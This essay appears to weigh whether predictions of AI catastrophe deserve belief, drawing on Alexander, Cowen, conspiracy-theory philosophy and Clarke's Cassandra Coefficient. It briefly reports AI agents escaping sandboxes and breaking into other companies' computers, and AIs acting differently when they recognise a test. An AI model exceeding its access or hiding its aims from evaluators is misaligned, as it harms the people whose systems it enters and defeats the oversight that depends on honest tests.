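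He puts most of the blame on the queen, who asked for warnings but rewarded reassurance. He thinks she should have judged each alarm by whether the signs justified it, and kept separate teams that didn't talk to one another. She could also have dumped something foul-smelling beside the volcano to see who reported it. He also suggests that she estimate how often a competent institute should raise an alarm, and become suspicious if it stays silent for too long. This would have caught the cult early, because honest experts who raise a false alarm once every twenty years on average have less than a 1% chance of staying silent for a century.

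Mowshowitz also objects that warnings can be worthless. In another of Alexander's fables, a forecaster in a port always says that no hurricane is coming, and becomes rich and respected before a hurricane finally sinks the ships. Other forecasters had worried more often, and merchants who listened to them gave up voyages. Mowshowitz says the ships should have sailed anyway if a worried forecast meant only a 2% chance of a hurricane. He imagines a shaman who warns of hurricanes whenever a throw of bones comes out badly. The rock is better than the shaman, because it misses the same hurricanes and frightens nobody. He accepts that the calculation looks very different if the hurricane stands for an unsafe AI that could kill everyone.

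Alexander avoids the problem of the shaman by stipulating that the lava really changes colour before an eruption. With AI, people disagree about whether the apparent warning signs are real. Hinton and Bengio think they see signs of danger in how present systems behave, while LeCun sees bad engineering in the same systems. No one has watched an AI catastrophe build up, so no one has been able to learn which signs come before one.

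The fable also doesn't show that an eruption is likely. In a year with no unusual signs, the right answer to the queen's question is 1 in 1,000. A debunker could accept everything Alexander says and still give AI extinction a very low probability, as long as the estimate was based on something other than a habit of saying no.

### One false alarm about coffee

Two years later, Alexander's "Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument" (2024) addressed a cruder form of scepticism. Someone on Twitter had posted a long thread about how people used to fear coffee, arguing that fears about AI are just as silly. Alexander couldn't see how the conclusion about AI followed from the history of coffee. He compared it to reasoning that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a kind of fish.

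Alexander tried to find a better argument behind it. Perhaps people mean that new technologies rarely go wrong, but they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Perhaps they mean that the world has never ended, but most of these scares were about many deaths rather than everyone's. If the example is meant to remind readers of other panics they have seen, someone else can remind them of tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, which people feared too little until the harm was done. For the argument to work, the sceptic would have to show that groundless panics are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander thought that nobody had done so.

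Even the coffee example is shaky. According to the thread, kings and queens feared that coffee houses would breed revolution. Readers pointed out to Alexander that people did plan revolutions in coffee houses, in England and France.

A list of false alarms can still be evidence, depending on how someone compiled it. Alexander uses the war in Ukraine as an example. If someone looking for reasons to expect a Russian victory reports that Russia has good tanks, we learn almost nothing, because each side in a long war will be better at something. If someone picked one aspect of the war at random and found Russia ahead, that would be weak evidence that Russia would win.

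Suppose a reader doesn't know whether 50% or 90% of alarming claims are false. A writer who looks for a false alarm will find one in either case, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence for either rate. A claim drawn at random is 1.8 times as likely to be false if the rate is 90% as if it is 50%. Ten random draws that all turn out false multiply the odds in favour of the 90% rate by more than 350. The reader could then be fairly sure that 90% of alarming claims are false, but one in ten would still be true, and the reader would have to find out whether the warning about AI more closely resembles the true claims or the false ones.

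Alexander then noticed that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who takes the danger seriously, likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had enjoyed this story as a warning against being sure that superintelligence is impossible. But it is a single case, which Russell chose because of how it ended. It shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, which hardly anyone denies, and experts have also been right, as they were about perpetual-motion machines.

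Yudkowsky and Soares come close to making the same mistake on the website for their book. In *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, they agree that people often overreact, then list dangers that were real. Some Jews in Germany in 1935 saw the signs and left, while others dismissed the warnings as alarmist and died. Chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer until countries banned them by treaty. These are chosen examples too, and they prove only that some warnings are true, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim more than that. They conclude that neither "ignore every warning" nor "believe every warning" works, and that one has to look at the details of each case.

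The best defence of the coffee argument came from one of Alexander's readers, who suggested that people are really using a different rule, that threats seldom materialise when the person describing them gains from being believed. The reader had in mind a Herman Melville story in which a salesman goes from house to house during a thunderstorm, frightening people into buying lightning rods. The rule is sensible, and it fits the history of coffee fairly well, since sellers of alcohol were among those who spoke against it. But it only justifies ignoring the warning. The salesman would say the same thing in any weather, so his warning is not evidence either way, and the chance of lightning is the same as it was before he came. The rule also applies to people who offer reassurance, such as Huang, who sells the chips that AI runs on.

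Another reader defended a similar argument about the young, whom old people have always considered worse than their own generation. If the complaint is the same in every century, it probably comes from something about growing old and says little about young people. Landau-Taylor's history of apocalyptic fears works in the same way. It requires a long run of cases and some reason to think that people would have complained anyway, and one story about coffee supplies neither. (The ancient quotation that people usually cite about the young, supposedly from Plato, is a fake.)

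Some lists of false alarms are repeated warnings about the same thing as it gets stronger. In another of Alexander's examples, a person tries 100 mg of an untested drug, then 250, then 500, while a friend warns each time that it might not be safe. By then the friend looks like a fraud, and the next dose, 1,000 mg, is fatal. Critics of AI warnings point out that people worried about earlier, weaker models that proved harmless. Alexander replies that "this will happen eventually, and it might be now" doesn't become a failed prediction just because it didn't happen this time.

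Both sides are partly right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at any dose, and otherwise it becomes fatal at one of ten steps, each equally likely. The first step has a 5% chance of killing. After five safe steps, the chance that the drug is harmless has risen from 50% to 67%, so the person taking it is right to feel encouraged. But the chance that the next step kills has also risen, from 5% to nearly 7%.

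### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has a more thoughtful reason for being unmoved by predictions of doom. In a March 2023 essay, which the Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023), he argues that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology, just as nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had any real idea what would follow. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He adds that destruction is easier to imagine than a complicated world that holds together, so people who argue about the future for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism.

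Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog). The fallacy is to reason that since we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would be reassured by having no idea what would happen next.

Alexander looks for a sound argument that Cowen might have meant, and rejects three. One is that inventions have a very low base rate of killing everyone, since a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming have not done so. Alexander answers that a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times, and that the earlier one has always died out. He uses this count to show that a base rate can't settle the question until someone has argued for one reference class over the other,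 and doesn't mean it as a serious estimate.

The next argument is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, and so has a chance of about 1%. By that reasoning, thinking up more harmless reasons for the starship's visit would make it safer. The last argument is that a claim without proof has a probability of zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, before anyone had studied the question.

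Alexander put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, and complained that Cowen gave no number. But he is wrong to say that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Told only that an object has a colour, such a person would have to give 50% to red, 50% to blue and 50% to green. The 50% depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which was also the problem with counting the aliens' motives.

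Cowen called the reply a "gross misrepresentation" in *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said Alexander had ignored his point that all this is happening anyway, the competition with China, and Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. Alexander answered again, and *Open Thread 270*, a post on his blog, says they were partly arguing about whether Alexander had misunderstood the original essay.

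Cowen has some grounds for complaint. In his essay he supports research on making AI safe, some of which he has funded, and he argues mainly about what to do. He says the calm that Americans have lived in for decades is about to end whatever they decide, and that if they stop, China may build the technology instead. Someone who gave extinction a 10% chance could agree with all of that, so it doesn't help a debunker judge whether the warning is true. Cowen is less agnostic on that question than he says. He calls extinction a "distant possibility" and expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, but he would have no basis for either judgment if he really couldn't attach probabilities to the future.

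Mowshowitz objected to treating extinction as a single scenario. In *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI* he says he would apply Cowen's agnosticism to almost any other technology. But he thinks that once the intelligence steering events is no longer human, most outcomes are terrible by his values, and that this holds even without many of the detailed assumptions. If he is right, not knowing the details is not a reason to expect a good outcome. LeCun would reject the premise, since he doesn't expect AI to end up steering events. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued more simply that an engineer can predict that a particular reactor design will melt down without knowing how nuclear power will affect civilisation.

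Cowen had asked for historical reasoning, and Leopold Aschenbrenner supplied some. Cowen had recommended Aschenbrenner's writing on AI safety in the same post in which he dismissed Alexander's. *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* argues that AGI will in effect be the most powerful weapon ever made. Aschenbrenner infers from history that America must build it before China does and must have reliable control over it, which it isn't on course to have. So historical reasoning doesn't obviously support going ahead and hoping for the best.

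Since then Cowen has mostly asked people worried about AI risk for better evidence. On a May 2023 podcast, which he linked in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he said that they needed to make a more convincing case and were too ready to give the state more power over a risk that is far from certain. He also challenged them to produce a proper mathematical model. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an actual mathematical model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited people to bet on whether he would acknowledge one by that October. Building a model would force people to state their assumptions, which is a good reason to want one, but the model wouldn't supply the numbers to put into it.

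More recently he has asked for predictions that people could invest in. Matthew Yglesias took this up in September 2026, in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. He reported that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI was mostly optimistic, and that some of it, such as buying shares in Nvidia, had paid off well. This suggests that they judged well how capable AI would become. Investments can't test the prediction of extinction, though, because nobody would be alive to collect the return.

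### Warnings from the people who build it

People who worry about AI often say that their warning differs from the fear of coffee because it comes from people who build the technology. One of Alexander's readers thought that powerful people often panic about things they don't understand, and that ordinary complaints about AI and jobs or misinformation might fit that pattern. But the reader thought Hinton, Bengio and Russell had more in common with the Manhattan Project scientists who warned that the nuclear bomb could lead to human extinction.

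People seldom gain by calling their own work dangerous, so it should count for something when they do. Hinton gave up his job at Google in 2023 and, as the editor's note to Cowen's essay records, told the New York Times that companies shouldn't scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it. Advertising may explain some of what the heads of AI companies say, since calling a product dangerous also suggests that it is powerful. But it is a poor explanation for Hinton's warning, because he had just left Google.

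Such warnings should move a sceptic less if builders often give them about technologies that turn out to be safe, and nobody has counted how often they do. Suppose that leading builders would warn about 80% of the technologies that could cause a catastrophe and 20% of those that could not. Their warning would then multiply the odds by four. Someone who had given AI catastrophe a 1% chance should raise that to about 4%, which is too high to dismiss but far below the confidence of Yudkowsky and Soares.

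A thousand builders don't multiply the odds by four a thousand times, because their views aren't independent. Many of them have read the same essays and talked to the same colleagues, so Alexander's objection about ten experts with one rock also applies to the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Some also went into AI because they already feared it, so their fear is based less on what they have seen inside the companies than an outsider might assume.

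Other builders, such as LeCun, disagree. So do Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company and would gain from being believed. A worried writer can quote Hinton and a sceptical one can quote LeCun, but both would be choosing an expert who agrees with them, as the coffee thread's author did. A survey is better evidence than either quote because its authors don't pick the answers. The median of 5% in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers is well below Hinton's figure, but far higher than anyone would give to a scare like Nibiru.

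Builders also know more about some parts of the prediction than others. They are the first to see what new systems can do and how often those systems do something nobody wanted, so their opinion should count most on whether AI will be very capable and whether it will stay under control. *Pacing the Frontier* covers only those subjects. Years of training neural networks teach builders very little about whether an AI that escaped control could defeat everyone who tried to stop it, because that depends on armies, power grids and governments.

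## The case for judging each warning on its own evidence

Landau-Taylor's history of failed apocalypses and Alexander's fable of the debunker both concern alarming claims as a class. For about thirty years philosophers have argued over whether it is reasonable to reject conspiracy theories as a class, and most of them think people have to examine each theory separately. Their arguments don't automatically apply to warnings about AI, because those are forecasts, while a conspiracy theory usually explains something that has already happened. But the debate produced a test for when believing a theory requires too much distrust, and one can apply it both to predictions of AI catastrophe and to the popular suspicion that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products.

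### Popper's attack and Pigden's reply

Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), attacked "the conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a social event means finding the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. He thought this view was left over from religion, because people who no longer believed that Homer's gods arranged events now believed that powerful men did. He accepted that people conspire. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, he thought that few conspiracies succeed, because few things turn out exactly as anyone intended, and that social science should explain the consequences nobody intended. In his example, a man who wants to buy a house doesn't want house prices to rise, but he helps to raise them by entering the market.

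Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, replied that Popper had refuted a view nobody holds. Even politicians who see plots everywhere don't believe that every plot succeeds, since they spend their time trying to foil them. And plots can explain a good deal without explaining everything. Pigden is willing to reject a particular theory because the supposed plotters never met or lacked the means, but not because it is called a conspiracy theory. In court in the 1980s, a lawyer asked Sir Robert Armstrong, the British Cabinet Secretary, whether the government had let a friendly author publish a story about the security service so that no hostile journalist would break it. Armstrong called this "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and said it was untrue, but Pigden thinks it was probably true.

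A sceptic who answers Hinton with a list of false alarms makes a similar mistake, because the list refutes only the belief that every alarm is true, which nobody holds.

### Keeley's test

In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), Keeley looked for a way to reject bad conspiracy theories without investigating them, as David Hume had tried to do with miracles. The bad ones contradict an official account, assume sinister intentions, connect events that seem unrelated, involve a well-guarded secret, and rely heavily on details that the official account can't explain. But Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair had all these features, and both happened. Keeley concluded that no such list can separate the good theories from the bad in advance.

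He also rejected the common complaint that nobody could prove these theories wrong. Physicists can insist on testable predictions about neutrinos because neutrinos don't try to avoid detection. Anyone investigating conspirators, who do, should expect missing and misleading evidence.

Keeley's own objection is that people can often keep believing a conspiracy theory only by distrusting more and more people and institutions. His main example is the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. A jury convicted Timothy McVeigh, but a rival theory holds that agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had been watching the bombers, failed to stop them and covered up the failure. Keeley finds this far from absurd, since law-enforcement agencies have covered up their own incompetence before. But the FBI also investigated and reported no such thing, so a believer has to add the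 FBI to the conspiracy, and then the reporters who must have come across the truth. A believer who keeps doing this eventually distrusts so many of the usual sources of knowledge that they have no good reason to believe anything. Holocaust deniers are in this position, because anyone who could fake six million deaths could fake nearly any other part of history.

Large conspiracies are also hard to keep secret. Suppose each person involved independently has a 1% chance of talking (an invented figure). Ten people then have a 90% chance of keeping the secret, a hundred have a 37% chance, and a thousand have less than one chance in 20,000. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, warns that the chance of someone talking depends on circumstances. A plotter may be afraid to confess until the government changes, and some conspirators employ murderous enforcers. So silence can justify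 doubting a conspiracy theory without proving it false.

Keeley begins by asking readers which popular conspiracy theories they have heard of and are tempted to believe, including that aliens mutilate cattle and that the US National Security Agency monitors and records all transatlantic communications. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed surveillance so extensive that the second theory looked like an exaggeration of something real. A reader who had dismissed the whole list in 1999 would have been badly wrong about that theory.

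### Watergate

In June 1972 police arrested five burglars in the Democratic Party's offices in Washington's Watergate building. Washington Post reporters Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein connected the burglars to President Nixon's re-election campaign, and the White House denied it. Dentith suspects that for some time many other journalists thought Woodward and Bernstein had a conspiracy theory with little evidence behind it. Keeley points out that Nixon's people were obstructing the investigation, so anyone who insisted that the theory be easy to disprove would have given up on it too early.

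Particularists, who want to judge each theory on its own evidence, like the Watergate case because a rule of dismissing conspiracy theories would have given the wrong answer. Taylor and Buenting (2010), in *Conspiracy Theories and Fortuitous Data*, use it to defend the view. But Watergate also passes Keeley's test, because believers needed to distrust fewer institutions as the evidence came in. Prosecutors, a Senate committee and finally Nixon's own tape recordings confirmed the story, and by the time he resigned in August 1974, believers had to distrust only the president and the people around him. Believers in the Oklahoma City theory had to distrust more institutions as the evidence came in.

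Cassam (2023) draws a different lesson in *Conspiracy Theories*. Woodward and Bernstein were professional reporters with solid evidence and a senior source inside the FBI. Most people who promote conspiracy theories are amateurs with neither. His example is Richard Popkin, an eminent historian of philosophy who wrote a book arguing that a conspiracy was behind the assassination of President Kennedy. Popkin had no special knowledge of gunshot wounds and no inside source, so Cassam thinks a reader could reasonably have been suspicious of the theory before reading it.

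### Generalists and particularists

Cassam defends a form of generalism, the view that conspiracy theories as a class deserve disbelief or at least initial suspicion. Dentith, a leading particularist, defines a conspiracy theory as any theory about a conspiracy. By that definition, the official account of the 11 September 2001 attacks is a conspiracy theory, because al-Qaeda planned them in secret. Cassam uses the term only for theories that are speculative, amateurish, convoluted, contrary to received opinion, and "self-sealing", meaning that believers treat evidence against the theory as the conspirators' work. Theories with these features are usually false.

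Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the definitions. Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, complain that the neutral definition makes generalism obviously false and particularism trivially true. Another definition can make generalism true instead. *Genuine Generalism* (2025) proposes defining conspiracy theories as theories undermined by the testimony of better-placed experts, so it follows directly that people shouldn't believe them.

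Cassam thinks the two views are compatible, since one can be suspicious of a theory at first and still examine it. Speakers at AAP (2026), a philosophy conference, argued that generalists who ask only for this initial suspicion hold a much weaker view than they claim. In Bayesian terms, though, the suspicion is a low prior, and how much it matters depends on the evidence. Suppose 1% of the theories Cassam has in mind are true. Evidence that is twice as probable if a theory is true than if it is false would raise its chance only to 2%, so the theory would still be very unlikely. An authentic recording of the plotters might be a thousand times as probable if the theory is true, which would raise its chance to 91% despite the initial suspicion.

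Nobody has time to investigate everything, and Dentith accepts that people may use their suspicions to decide what to look at first. But setting a theory aside to save time doesn't show that it is false. A debunker who says "I haven't looked into AI, and it sounds like the others" has honestly explained why they have no opinion. That is still a poor reason not to look, because Hinton and LeCun openly disagree and the possible harm is so large.

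A narrower class of claims can also justify a firmer judgement. Cassam sees no need to weigh the merits of each new theory about a Jewish plot to rule the world, because he knows where such theories come from and what people use them for. A debunker who has checked many doomsday dates from self-declared psychics can dismiss the next one with similar confidence. But this experience is little help in judging warnings from people who build neural networks.

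### Whether the AI prediction needs a cover-up

Nibiru could have existed only if thousands of astronomers were keeping quiet about it. But Hinton could be right about AI catastrophe even if everybody at every AI company were telling the truth, and many of them say publicly that the risk is real. So in its basic form, the prediction easily passes Keeley's test.

Some versions require more distrust. Yudkowsky and Soares discount an AI's friendliness because its makers trained it to be friendly, and S.K. discounts good behaviour in tests because the AI may know it is being tested. This resembles the way a conspiracy theorist treats contrary evidence, but Keeley's remark about neutrinos partly excuses it. An AI that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, so researchers are right to consider that it could mislead them. The excuse weakens if the distrust keeps growing. Suppose researchers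 found no hostile aims in tests, then none in years of ordinary use, then none when they learned to read the AI's internal workings, and each time a believer answered that the AI must be hiding its aims even better. The believer would be reasoning like someone who adds the FBI to the Oklahoma City plot.

That hasn't happened, because the people who are worried also have positive evidence. They can cite the agents' attack on Hugging Face, which nobody disputes, although LeCun and Hinton explain it differently.

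Yudkowsky's near-certainty also requires distrust of experts. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of his and Soares's book, credits him with founding the field of AI safety. It says that the institute he started has become increasingly isolated and now considers the rest of the field delusional about how obviously doomed humanity is. But Yudkowsky only has to suppose that these people are mistaken, and people can share a mistake without coordinating or keeping a secret, so the arithmetic about leaks doesn't count against him. He still has to explain why so many people who have studied the same problem, and who mostly share his worry, are less certain than he is.

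Anyone who uses the definition in *Genuine Generalism* should treat Hinton and Yudkowsky differently. Experts at least as well placed as LeCun share Hinton's worry, so LeCun's testimony alone can't undermine it. Yudkowsky's claim that everyone will almost certainly die conflicts with what most AI researchers told Grace and colleagues, and half of those surveyed put the risk at 5% or less.

### Telling a Cassandra from a crank

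In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy tried to work out which warnings deserve attention. Clarke is a former White House counter-terrorism chief who had warned about al-Qaeda before 2001, and Eddy runs an intelligence firm. They use the term "Cassandra", after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed, for an expert who correctly foresees a disaster and is ignored. One was Ivor van Heerden, who modelled storm surges at Louisiana State University and concluded before Hurricane Katrina that the levees around New Orleans were far too weak. Another was Harry Markopolos, an analyst who went to the US financial regulator six times with calculations to show that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud.

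From such cases they built the Cassandra Coefficient. It has 24 factors in four groups, covering the warning, the people who must act on it, the person giving it and the critics. The user rates each group as high, medium, low or absent, according to The Washington Times (2017). Clarke told Big Think that the person giving the warning is the most important of the four. A Cassandra is an internationally recognised expert who works from data, typically has never predicted a disaster before, and feels personally responsible for making people listen. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke added that Cassandras also show their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong.

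Clarke also asks whether a warning's critics dispute the data or reject the warning out of hand, and whether anyone is paying them. The people who must act often have other plans, can't follow the mathematics, or think the disaster impossible because it has never happened. Clarke's candidates for a present-day Cassandra include David Morrison, the astronomer who debunked Nibiru. On this view, people are wrong to laugh at his warning about asteroids.

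Clarke and Eddy's book includes AI among its present-day dangers and presents Yudkowsky as the possible Cassandra. In a 2017 commentary for the news site GeekWire, they recalled the engineers who had warned about the faulty seals that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and asked, without answering, whether Yudkowsky was another such case. He had told them that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away, and that people would have to prepare without knowing which.

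Yudkowsky fits Clarke's own description of a Cassandra poorly. Clarke and Eddy call him a "divisive figure", and in 2017 he had no data about superintelligent machines, because none existed. He had also predicted disaster before. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) reports that he once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer rightly adds that one can be a "serial doom-monger, and still be right". Hinton, whose expertise nobody questions, fits the description much better. Yet both men warn that AI could kill everyone, and the chance of that doesn't depend on who is speaking. The Cassandra coefficient can at most help someone decide whom to trust when they can't examine the argument.

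Clarke's test of critics also gives mixed results. Lewis dismisses the AI danger as one more panic, the kind of rejection Clarke distrusts. Other critics examine the argument in detail. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, is by a writer who has argued with Yudkowsky for years and agrees with about half of what he says. It concludes that he and Soares defend three of their premises at length but barely argue for two others that are equally important. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) treats the case as undecided. Barnett and colleagues dispute the comparison with evolution that the case relies on. A particularist would want this kind of criticism, and by Clarke's standard it makes the warning less likely to be one that people are wrongly ignoring.

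A more basic problem is that many of the 24 factors seem to measure whether people will ignore a warning, and it isn't clear that they help show whether it is true. Clarke himself, in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, lists biases and existing agendas among the main reasons experts go unheard. People ignore true warnings that sound outlandish, but they also ignore false ones, which are probably far more common. One of the factors is an off-putting personality, which Cassandras may often have, but cranks often have one too.

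Peter McCluskey's *Book review* (2018) of *Warnings* makes the strongest case that nobody has shown the method to work. McCluskey, a professional investor, says thousands of people as competent as the book's Cassandra for the 2008 bank crisis are always warning that some company is in trouble. He ignores most of them because their correct warnings look too much like their mistaken ones. When he used the coefficient to score the Madoff warnings, he rated the person giving them high, the decision-makers moderate, and both the warning itself and the critics low. He concluded that the method would have led him to give a correct warning somewhat low priority. He also tried it on al-Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s, underdiagnosed thyroid disease, and dihydrogen monoxide (a joke name for water that pranksters use to frighten people), and his answer each time was "maybe".

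Clarke and Eddy can't answer him with the book's cases, because they started mainly from disasters and looked back for someone who had predicted them. They spend little time on failed warnings such as the Y2K computer bug. A reader of Clarke's article pointed out that anyone could start a blog for every major city, predict an economic collapse in each, and be right about a few. To test the coefficient, someone would have to score a large set of old warnings without knowing how they turned out, then see whether the true ones scored higher. McCluskey also found a serious error in the chapter on AI, where Clarke and Eddy claim that nearly all the relevant experts expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, within seventy years. He says fewer than half did.

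Clarke's practical advice is more modest than his coefficient. According to IBM, he told Harvard Business Review's podcast that people who hear a warning should try to disprove it and, if they can't, keep an eye on it. Few people could disprove a warning that a given company will fail, so following this advice would mean watching many things. But watching often takes little effort, and people can do it without believing the warning.

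### Who gains from the fear, and who from the denial

Many people skip the evidence about AI and ask who profits. Some suspect that AI companies spread fear to make their products seem powerful, or to get frightened governments to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Others suspect that the industry, with vast sums at stake, pays people to reassure the public, as the tobacco industry paid experts to deny that smoking was harmful.

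The fear of AI catastrophe began before the companies suspected of inventing it had anything to sell. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, says Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, and OpenAI dates from 2015. His warnings seem to have influenced the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, has credited Yudkowsky with getting him and many others interested in AGI and with a crucial influence on the founding of OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Soares cite these remarks, and a *Book review* on the forum GreaterWrong quotes them. Transformer's *Book Review* describes his warnings about AI's power as intoxicating to the people who went on to build it. Talk of danger can evidently attract talent and perhaps investors, so people who suspect it of working as advertising are partly right, although the companies did not invent the fear.

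The suspicion that AI companies use fear to obtain regulation also has some basis. In May 2023 Altman asked a US Senate committee for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems, which would have burdened smaller rivals. But companies that wanted regulation should welcome it, and AI companies have often resisted it. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, while Anthropic, after amendments, thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence altogether, so their warning is hard to explain as advertising for AI companies.

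A modest version of the suspicion requires no deceit, since an executive can sincerely believe in the danger and also notice that talking about it is good for business. But if the whole fear is a marketing trick, Hinton must be in on it or taken in by it, even after leaving Google. So must academics with no shares in any company, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A debunker who believes this has accepted a bad kind of conspiracy theory, because they must count each new person who gives a warning as another plotter or dupe, which is the growth that Keeley warned about.

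The suspicion that sceptics deny the danger for money fits some of them better than others. Huang sells AI chips, and Barnett and colleagues own an AI company. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch a political fund of more than $100 million to fight strict regulation of AI. This shows that the industry spends heavily to avoid rules, but not that the sceptics are insincere. LeCun kept his opinion after leaving Meta, as Hinton did after leaving Google, although LeCun then started his own AI company. Marcus, who has criticised the industry for years, also rejects the prediction of imminent extinction. Tobacco companies publicly denied a danger that they knew about, whereas several AI companies openly acknowledge the danger of AI.

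Motives do affect how much weight testimony deserves. The builder in the earlier example would warn about 80% of the technologies that could cause a catastrophe and 20% of those that could not, so a warning multiplies the odds of danger by four. But if there is an even chance that the builder is really a salesman who would give the warning regardless, the chance of hearing it rises to 90% when the danger is real and 60% when it isn't. The warning then multiplies the odds by only 1.5. An expert's reassurance loses weight in the same way if there is an even chance that the expert is a paid denier. With the same figures, the denial divides the odds by only 1.5, whereas one known to be honest would divide them by four.

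A speaker's self-interest is a reason to give less weight only to claims they ask others to take on trust. Huang's interest in selling chips is a reason to give less weight to his assurance that extinction is impossible, but it doesn't weaken LeCun's point that badly designed sandboxes let the agents out, because engineers can check it. OpenAI might profit from seeming to own a dangerously powerful product, but its agents still broke into another company's computers.

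## Whether skill at debunking carries over to forecasts

A debunker who turns from miracle cures to AI brings a readiness to reject claims, and perhaps also an ability to tell sound claims from unsound ones. Only the ability helps in judging a warning that might be true. Psychologists have tested whether training people to spot falsehoods gives them this ability or only makes them readier to reject claims. The participants were mostly members of the public judging news headlines, so the results are better evidence about brief training than about what a professional like Morrison knows.

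### What people learn from practising on falsehoods

The best-known training is Bad News, a free online game that more than a million people have played. The player pretends to spread fake news and wins followers by using six tricks, such as impersonating someone or inventing a conspiracy theory. Its designers compare it to a vaccine, because people who have handled a weak dose of manipulation should recognise it later. In a typical experiment, people rate the reliability of headlines before and after playing. They trust fake headlines less afterwards, and researchers at first took this as evidence that the game worked.

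A player who had merely become suspicious of everything would also trust fake headlines less, so researchers need to include true headlines as well. Even then, Higham and other psychologists have pointed out that comparing the average ratings can mislead. Suppose a reader finds true headlines somewhat more plausible than false ones on average, and believes any headline above a certain level of plausibility. If the reader sets that level low, they might believe 98% of true headlines and 84% of false ones, a difference of 14 percentage points. If they then raise the level without getting any better at judging plausibility, the shares might drop to 69% and 31%. The difference would grow to 38 points, and the reader would seem better at telling true headlines from false ones when they had only become stricter.

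Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing the shares at every level of strictness, a method called receiver operating characteristic analysis. It gives the chance that a person will rate a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives a score of 50%. Becoming stricter doesn't change the score, so the reader in the example would score 76% before and after.

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) used this method to reanalyse five earlier studies of such games. They found that players had become more likely to call any headline false, but were generally no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

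*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) examines the two exceptions. In one study, the researchers had made up the fake headlines but taken the true ones from famous news stories, which people already rated near the top of the scale before they played. In the other, 1,002 people in India clearly improved, but all of them saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 other Indians and swapped the order of the two sets for about half of them. This time players got no better at telling true headlines from false ones, though they didn't become more suspicious either.

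Other psychologists disagree. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and short videos improve discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, quotes the team as finding no general rise in suspicion. Both sides have a stake in the result, since Sander van der Linden, a member of the team, co-wrote the first evaluation of the game Bad News, and Higham has published criticism of it for years. The American Psychological Association suggests in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* that the design of the experiments may cause some of the suspicion, for example by showing people more false headlines than true ones. In the Indian experiments, six of every eight headlines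 were fake.

If a test full of fakes can make people suspicious in half an hour, years of working on mostly false claims, such as the Nibiru doomsday prediction, might well do the same to a debunker.

Other kinds of instruction can also lower belief in true claims. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed posts on an imitation social media site to 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Different groups saw fact-checks, tips for spotting fake news, or news coverage of misinformation, and a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated several true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, nearly all the material lowered belief in both the false claims and the true ones. The effects in Hong Kong pointed the same way but were too small to distinguish from chance. Versions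 the team had tried to improve, such as tips on spotting bias instead of fakes, did no better. All the effects had gone when the team questioned the Americans again a week later, so a few fact-checks are unlikely to make people permanently more sceptical.

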